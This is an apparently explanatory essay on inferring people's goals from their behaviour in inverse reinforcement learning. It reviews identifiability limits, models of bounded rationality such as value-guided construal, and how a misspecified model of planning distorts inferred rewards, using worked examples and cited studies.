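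The proof shows that the true explanation isn't clearly simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is much more complex. They think a good account of someone's goals must contain information that isn't in the behaviour, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This argument is less convincing than the proof, because if tastes and biases produce the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour may well include them.

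Even then, the true explanation would only tie with the others. A small difference in length could still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which explanation is longer depends on the programming language, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

### What resource rationality rules out

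A resource-rational agent does as well as its computation allows. This rules out the anti-rational walker, who has already worked out which shop is worse and could go to the better one without further thought. It also rules out the indifferent walker if thinking takes any effort, because someone with nothing to gain wouldn't make the effort to tell the two layouts apart.

The walker could still be rational, with rewards that exactly fit its behaviour. To rule out that explanation, an observer must also assume that a shop is worth the same to the walker regardless of the street layout.

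Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as sensible that can't be learned from observation alone. They mention resource rationality as a possible source, since many biases might be efficient in the environment where humans evolved. But they think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that human goals differ from what evolution selects for. The second objection is weaker against models such as value-guided construal, which evaluate a plan by the agent's own rewards in the current task. It does apply when someone defends a harmful habit, such as the pruning that Huys and colleagues found, by saying that it was once useful elsewhere.

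The same action can also be sensible planning for opposite goals if the agent's beliefs differ. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, and think from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the four tens. Either way she is planning well, so an observer can't identify her goal by assuming she is resource-rational.

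### Low reward or high cost?

Assuming a resource-rational walker also leaves some uncertainty about the numbers. The table starts from the walker who values A at 10 and makes two changes:

| Walker | Value of A | Value of B | Effort of finding A | Size of random errors (1/β) | Chooses A, both in view | Chooses A, search needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 90% | 20% |
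| Likes A less, finds searching easy | 3.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 20% | 20% |
| Everything doubled | 20 | 12 | 13 | 3.6 | 90% | 20% |

On streets where the walker has to search for shop A, someone who places little value on A behaves exactly like someone for whom finding it takes a lot of effort. Walks with both shops in view can distinguish the two explanations, provided the walker's tastes stay the same. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) proves a similar result for rational inattention. Even an observer who knows an agent's information costs exactly can explain almost any behaviour in a single menu of options by choosing suitable rewards. Across several menus, the known costs do restrict how the agent can behave.

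As with the factory inspector, behaviour determines only the ratios, so no walk in any layout would reveal the doubling. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that a general test may recover even less. Unless the observer sets the exchange rate between reward and information cost beforehand, the test only ranks ways of paying attention by their information cost.

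The scale of a reward function matters when a helper has to weigh the walker's effort against somebody else's, or decide whether a sign is worth its price. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the scale as harmless because doubling it doesn't change what the agent prefers, and this is true if the helper only wants to know which shop the walker likes. To weigh efforts or prices, the helper needs an outside unit. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines the cost of information as the payoff a person gives up per unit of information, so if the payoffs are in dollars, the cost is too. This approach works best in experiments, where researchers set the payoffs.

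### When do several environments settle it?

Even an observer who knows exactly how an agent plans can't fully recover its rewards from one environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, which holds however much data there is. A noisy-rational agent behaves identically under r and under

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(next state)] − h(s)

where h can assign any number to each state. Suppose γ is 1, and h is 5 for a certain lane and 0 everywhere else. The walker then gains 5 on entering the lane and loses 5 on leaving it, so walking through it is worth the same as before. Now suppose roadworks divert everyone who turns towards the lane into a square. An observer who had inferred r′ would still expect a bonus of 5 for the turn, with no loss afterwards, and would wrongly predict that the walker will go out of their way to make it.

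Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy supplies 30 independent numbers, while the agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 431 by their count. They describe several ways to close the gap:

- **Different environments.** A proof by Cao and colleagues shows that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify a noisy-rational agent's rewards, up to an added constant.
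- **An anchor.** The observer can assume a known reward for one action in every state. A study of serialised fiction, for instance, set the reward for giving up on a story at 0. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong rewards.
- **Known beliefs.** Most models assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, which lets the observer estimate those beliefs from the facts.

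Researchers have also used known rewards to infer beliefs. A tennis player presumably wants to win, so where they serve shows how they think each direction affects their chances. Rawat and Rust cite a study arguing that professionals serve badly because these beliefs are distorted. Conversely, an observer who measured people's beliefs, for example by asking what odds they would give, could use those beliefs in place of the facts when estimating rewards.

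These results assume a planner with no limit on its computation. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on boundedly rational agents, or on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from mistaken beliefs. For boundedly rational agents, the environments probably also need to differ in how hard it is to plan. If the walker had to search equally hard for A in two cities, its behaviour in both would not show whether it dislikes A or dislikes searching.

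Some uses of goal inference don't require a unique answer. Rawat and Rust point to research showing that certain predictions hold for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI system's beliefs. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given all the beliefs the system might hold.

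### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could also use data to learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic, but an observer who assumes the student favours immediate rewards might conclude that they enjoy writing through the night.

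Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions, and they began by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also supplied the rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they also assumed that the person was close to optimal.

The simulated agents moved through grids of 14 by 14 squares, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six types of agent. One was optimal, and another looked only a short way ahead. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Of the last two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work and the other underestimated it. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

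The observer modelled the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated steps of calculating values. When the rewards in some tasks were known, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies until it predicted the agent's actions from the map and the rewards. They then held the network fixed and, for 1,000 other policies, adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched what the agent did. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

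To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally with it and calculated what share of the highest possible true reward this earned. Averaging their results separately for agents with and without random errors shows where learning helped:

| Observer's model of the planner | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
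| Network trained to be noisy-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network learned with no known rewards and no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation of a near-optimal plan, no network | 96% | 48% |

The main benefit of learning the planner was that the observer didn't need to know whether the agent made random errors. For agents that made no such errors, learning the planner gained nothing over the better of the two fixed assumptions. For agents that did make them, it gained about 8 percentage points when rewards were known and about 1 when they were not.

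Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the agents' biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. This is right for agents without random errors, since an exact planner did better than any network even though it ignored the agents' biases. But the exact planner did badly for most of the agents with random errors, perhaps because it expected too few errors. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise, but they report no results for one.

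When the observer had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, the score was 2.6 per cent for all 12 agents. One would expect this if the inferred rewards contained no information about the agent, though a failure in training could also explain it.

The scores may also overstate how accurately each method infers rewards. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer that correctly identifies the best square can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying, even if the other rewards it inferred are wrong.

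### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer an agent's rewards directly from its behaviour, without a planner. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. On the grids from Shah and colleagues' study, the network scored close to the maximum for all 12 agents. Evidently the behaviour contained enough information to infer the rewards, and the neural planner had limited the earlier results.

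Another experiment tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82 per cent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator moved the object no closer to its goal.

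In another test, the demonstrator reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The method still worked well when each goal led to a different wrong place. This shows how knowing the rewards during training can avoid the limit in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If the training examples include a demonstrator who always heads away from the goal, the observer can learn to reverse the inference.

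Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no method could do better on average. The proof assumes that behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. That condition is hard to meet with people, because their planning changes with practice and time pressure. It is also unclear where the known rewards would come from. Researchers can tell participants which goal to pursue, but people may plan differently for an assigned goal than for one of their own. All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated, and the harder task needed a lot of data. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the robot moved the object only 2 per cent of the way.

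The method also doesn't estimate the agent's limits. It might infer that the walker wants to go to A, but not whether a sign, a reminder or more time would help.

An observer who knows none of the rewards could instead assume a limit on how badly people do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator loses no more than a stated amount. Suppose the values of A and B add up to 1. If someone who goes to B loses at most 0.2, A is worth at most 0.6. If someone else with the same tastes goes to A and loses at most 0.1, A is worth at least 0.45. More demonstrators can narrow this range, and with the right variety of demonstrators, the observer can identify the correct set of reward functions even if none of them is close to optimal.

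But someone has to supply the limits, and even then the agent could value A and B equally, at 0.5 each. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore need another rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

### Could the observer look inside the agent, or ask?

People often agree when they infer one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, since their result applies to human observers too. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An observer that copies human assumptions will therefore copy some that are specific to a culture or a time.

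Richer data can replace some assumptions. An observer who could read the procedure Alice follows at the poker table might find that she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half. That would suggest she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she probably wants him to win. But the observer has to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. In a program, the variable names may show this. A brain has no such labels, so interpreting a scan would require further assumptions. Clicks, glances and pauses raise the same problem on a smaller scale. They rule out some planners, but an observer still has to assume that a click on a circle means the person is thinking about it.

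The observer could also ask the agent about its goals. An answer is still behaviour, and an anti-rational agent would give misleading answers as reliably as it makes bad choices. In practice, though, asking relies on the assumption that people usually try to tell the truth, which is much weaker than a full theory of how they plan. A larger difficulty is that people may not know their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

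People's answers about what they knew or considered are easier to check than their answers about what they value. A walker who says they hadn't realised there was a way to A should switch to A once there is a sign, while one who says they had considered A and prefer B should still go to B. By testing many walkers this way, an observer could learn how far to trust such answers, and then rely on them where nobody can put up a sign.

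## How badly does the wrong model of planning mislead an observer?

Signs, questions and extra time can help an observer test a model of how somebody plans, but in practice every such model will be misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the agent really plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Misspecification is manageable if a slight error about the planning leads to only a slight error about the goals, but it is much more serious if a slight error can cause a large one.

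### What short-sighted agents reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated agents, because nobody can choose a real person's biases or look up their true rewards. They began with the usual way of calculating an optimal plan, which builds up the value of each state from the immediate reward and the value of what follows. They then created biases by changing one part of the calculation at a time:

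| Part of the calculation | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random errors (the Boltzmann model) |
| Chances of each outcome | Optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control |
| Size of rewards | Giving losses a different weight from gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Weight given to the future | Hyperbolic discounting, a low discount factor or a fixed number of steps |

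In 20 small random tasks, an observer who knew the agent's bias used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions. When the observer saw enough behaviour, every bias except the one about gains and losses had some strength at which the reward was easier to infer than it was from an optimal agent.

An optimal agent may act the same way even when its goals differ. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward lies closer. An optimal agent always makes the detour to the 4, so its path doesn't show whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or 0. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1.

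Simulated drivers showed the same effect. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one a driver had. Some drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake because their reward functions gave speed enough weight. When drivers planned three steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

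This advantage depends on the observer knowing the bias. When it treated biased agents as noisy-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose a near café and a far café are each worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a walker, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The walker is too short-sighted to consider the far café, and goes to the near one whenever it is worth anything. In fact, the near café is worth 1 and the far one 4. Ignoring the distance, two observers would give these probabilities that the walker likes the far café better:

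| Walks to the near café | Noisy-rational observer (β = 1) | Observer who knows the walker is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| One | 12% | 30% |
| Five | 0.1% | 30% |

The noisy-rational observer treats each walk as a separate comparison of the two cafés, so it becomes more confident of the wrong answer as it sees more walks. The other observer learns from the first walk that the near café is worth something, and learns nothing more from later walks.

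The observer may not need to know the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noise. So did an observer who confused a fixed planning depth with a low discount factor. These results are encouraging for models of limited planning, though they come entirely from simulated agents.

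### Can a small error ruin the inference?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions are continuous, an observer whose model of the agent is only slightly wrong can still make a very large error about the reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

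In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It prefers low numbers if its reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer assumes the agent is noisy-rational, sees it pick 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose a quirk makes agents with θ near 0 pick numbers extremely close to 1 a billion times as often as the observer's model predicts. If those numbers span a trillionth of the interval, these agents still pick one of them less than once in a thousand choices, so the model predicts their behavior almost perfectly. When one of them does pick 1, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0, which is as wrong as the inference could be.

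Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to affect exactly the action the observer happens to see. They also prove a more reassuring result for the average over many possible sets of data:

E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence in the states the agent visits

The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one value of θ from another. With a divergence of 0.02 and c = 1, the squared error averages at most 0.04, so the estimate of θ is typically off by no more than 0.2. With the same divergence and c = 0.01, it could be off by 2.

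The result requires "strong log-concavity", which roughly means that as a reward θ rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid that violates this condition. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can't tell a low θ from a high one, and a slight error in the model could switch the inference from one to the other.

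In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the observer's error about the reward shrank steadily as its model of the agent improved. Some simulated agents crossed grids with lava and a 30 per cent chance of slipping, and either underestimated that chance or undervalued future rewards. Others played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position. The researchers also recorded ten people playing this game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these players, then gradually changed the observer's model from near-optimal play to the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model changed, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inference.

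This test was fairly easy for the observer. Its model moved directly towards the correct one, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave in place another that the first had been cancelling out. The observer also had to infer only one number.

### Which errors do standard methods tolerate?

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they require a guarantee for every possible reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposite. A method tolerates an error in its model if the reward function it infers is always close to the true one.

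*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that the noisy-rational model is robust to any error in β. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so an observer with the wrong β gets the scale of the rewards wrong but their ranking right. This is a strong argument for simple noise, because the observer needn't know how erratic an agent is. But this result requires β to be the same in all situations, and it wasn't for the walker choosing between the two shops.

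More generally, an observer who assumes an agent is noisily rational can infer a biased agent's goals fairly accurately only if that agent acts just as a noisily rational agent with nearly the same goals would. Two common errors violate this condition, however small they are.

**Wrong discount factors.** Suppose a walker can go home directly or through a lane. Two reward functions are identical except that the second adds 900 for entering the lane and subtracts 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the changes cancel (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), so an observer who assumes this γ can't tell which reward function is right. But if the walker's γ is really 0.91, the second reward function lowers the lane's value by 10, which could reverse the walker's choice.

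An observer who is wrong about what an agent believes its actions will do can misjudge what the agent wants. Suppose an agent believes a dry floor is icy, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent steps right in either case. An observer who assumes the agent knows the floor is dry will conclude that it likes moving straight right, even if it has the second reward function and dislikes doing so.

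These examples need rather strange rewards. With a bonus of 9 and a penalty of 10 in the lane, the same error in γ would change the lane's value by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions could avoid their negative results, provided the true one isn't among those ruled out. Such a restriction largely explains why Hong and colleagues' results differ, since the only unknown in their experiments was the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. An observer who already knows the general form of the goal can infer the rest with a rougher model of planning.

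Skalse's 2025 thesis, which has the same title as the 2024 paper, brings this theory together and considers restricted sets of rewards and guarantees that hold only with high probability. For hyperbolic discounters, even a correct model may be insufficient. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy for it.

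### What this means for construals

If an agent's construal omits an obstacle, the agent plans with the wrong dynamics, because it imagines walking through a square that is really blocked. Skalse and Abate's result about dynamics applies even if the agent is wrong about only one action in one state. An observer who assumes that the agent sees the whole task therefore has no general guarantee about the goal they infer, even if the agent has overlooked only one object.

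Suppose an agent hates bumping into furniture but leaves a couch out of its construal and walks into it. No bump can happen in the room it imagines, so it would take the same path whether the penalty for a bump was 0 points or 20. An observer who thinks the agent saw the couch will conclude that it doesn't mind bumps. A robot that guided the agent using this inferred reward function might steer it into more furniture.

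The observer could avoid this mistake by assuming that only destinations matter to the agent. But that wouldn't help with Alice, who didn't know she could get to the bakery. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a related mistake, in which the observer is wrong about which options the agent was choosing from. Skalse and Abate report that this second mistake can be catastrophic.

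However, many incomplete construals do no harm. In the maze with obstacles X and Y, an agent that ignores Y takes the same route as one that notices it. The KL divergence along that route is 0. If the other conditions of Hong and colleagues' result hold, ignoring Y therefore causes no error in the inferred reward. Their measure counts only the states an agent visits, unlike the performance limit that Rane and colleagues used.

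Value-guided construal also limits how bad the agent's plans can be. An agent that picks the best construal never loses more by leaving details out than it saves in effort. If attention takes little effort compared with what is at stake, the agent will make only minor mistakes, which a noisy-rational observer expects. But the agent may repeat the same mistake every time it faces the same maze, and the observer will then count each repetition as fresh evidence, as with the five walks to the café. Watching the agent in many different mazes should help, because its oversights are less likely to favour the same goal in all of them.

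### Noise that can become a habit

An observer may be able to allow for repeated mistakes without knowing their cause. One simple change is to let the amount of noise vary between situations, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) does by giving each state its own β. This helps if an agent is more erratic in some places than in others, but no sensible β explains why the walker usually passed over the better shop when it was hard to find.

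Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a bigger change. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate actions or paths:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

They also give extra weight to policies under which the agent takes the same action each time it reaches a given state. A policy that earns less is less likely, but an agent that follows one will keep doing so, so its past actions help predict its future ones.

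Their example is a person who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. An observer who already knows the rewards and uses the ordinary noisy-rational model learns nothing from this and still predicts B on the fifth day. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of people have a habit of taking A and 90 per cent of taking B, and that people follow their habit 95 per cent of the time. After four days of A, the odds that this person's habit is A are over 14,000 to 1, so the observer gives A a 95 per cent probability on the fifth day.

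The space of possible policies is too large for an exact calculation, so Laidlaw and Dragan train two neural networks, neither of which needs human data. The first produces a wide variety of policies that earn high rewards, and the second predicts the next action from what the agent has done so far.

Researchers tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary noisy-rational model predicted moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's games, although it learned from less than three minutes of each player's behaviour.

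The comparison partly tested how well each model predicted when players would stand still, which they did most of the time. The noisy-rational model did better when those moments were excluded, but still not as well as the other two. A version of the new method that had no information about the rewards predicted the remaining moves poorly, so information about what the players wanted did help.

The researchers also trained artificial partners for each model and paired them with a simulated human player. The partners trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with the noisy-rational one. Surprisingly, letting them remember the player's earlier actions made little difference. Their advantage may have come more from practising with varied partners than from adapting to one, but Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

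In all these tests, the model was given the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about rewards, but leave this to future work. The example of the two cafés suggests how large the gain might be. An observer who treated the five walks as one habit would give the far café a 12 per cent chance of being the favourite, instead of 0.1 per cent. This observer would be much less overconfident, but 12 per cent is still below the 30 per cent from the correct model.

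The observer also wouldn't know why the walker had the habit, so couldn't say whether a signpost to the far café would change it. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that the model may work badly for people who are far from optimal, because it assigns exponentially low probability to low-reward policies.

### When a detailed model does worse than noise

Apparent mistakes may be sensible choices. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the randomness in people's choices to things those people know and the observer doesn't. For example, a walker may pass shop A because it is raining, or because a friend is waiting near B. A noisy-rational observer allows for such reasons without identifying them, but an observer with a detailed model of attention may conclude that the walker overlooked A and keep sending them unwanted reminders.

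Sometimes a wrong model of the agent's limits only makes the observer too cautious. Suppose the café walker can see both cafés and prefers the near one. After five walks, the noisy-rational observer is rightly almost certain of this. The observer who assumes short sight still gives the far café a 30 per cent chance of being the favourite, and more walks like these will never make that observer more certain.

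At other times, the wrong model reverses the observer's conclusion. After ten walks in the layout where A was hard to find, the observer who assumed a thinking cost of 6.5 was almost certain the walker preferred A. If the walker finds searching easy, that observer is wrong and the noisy-rational observer is right.

There is little direct evidence on how often the wrong model of planning misleads an observer when the agents are people. In the colour game that Jacob and colleagues studied, inferring a computation budget for each level of difficulty gave slightly worse guesses about what speakers meant than the rival model, so adding a plausible limit doesn't always help.

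Research on gambling choices suggests that how much a model's errors matter depends on the amount of data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between pairs of gambles. With only 90 pairs to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. A detailed theory can therefore be very useful when data is scarce, even if its errors become a handicap when there is more data. This research tested how well models predict choices, not how well they recover goals.

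In the larger study, a mixture of the classic theories matched the neural network's accuracy and needed much less data to predict well. An observer could mix models of planning in the same way. Suppose the observer of the two shops thinks the search is equally likely to have a thinking cost of 6.5 or none. After the same ten walks, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 61 per cent that the walker prefers A. This conclusion is much weaker than the one either model gives alone, but ten walks in a single layout can't justify a stronger one.
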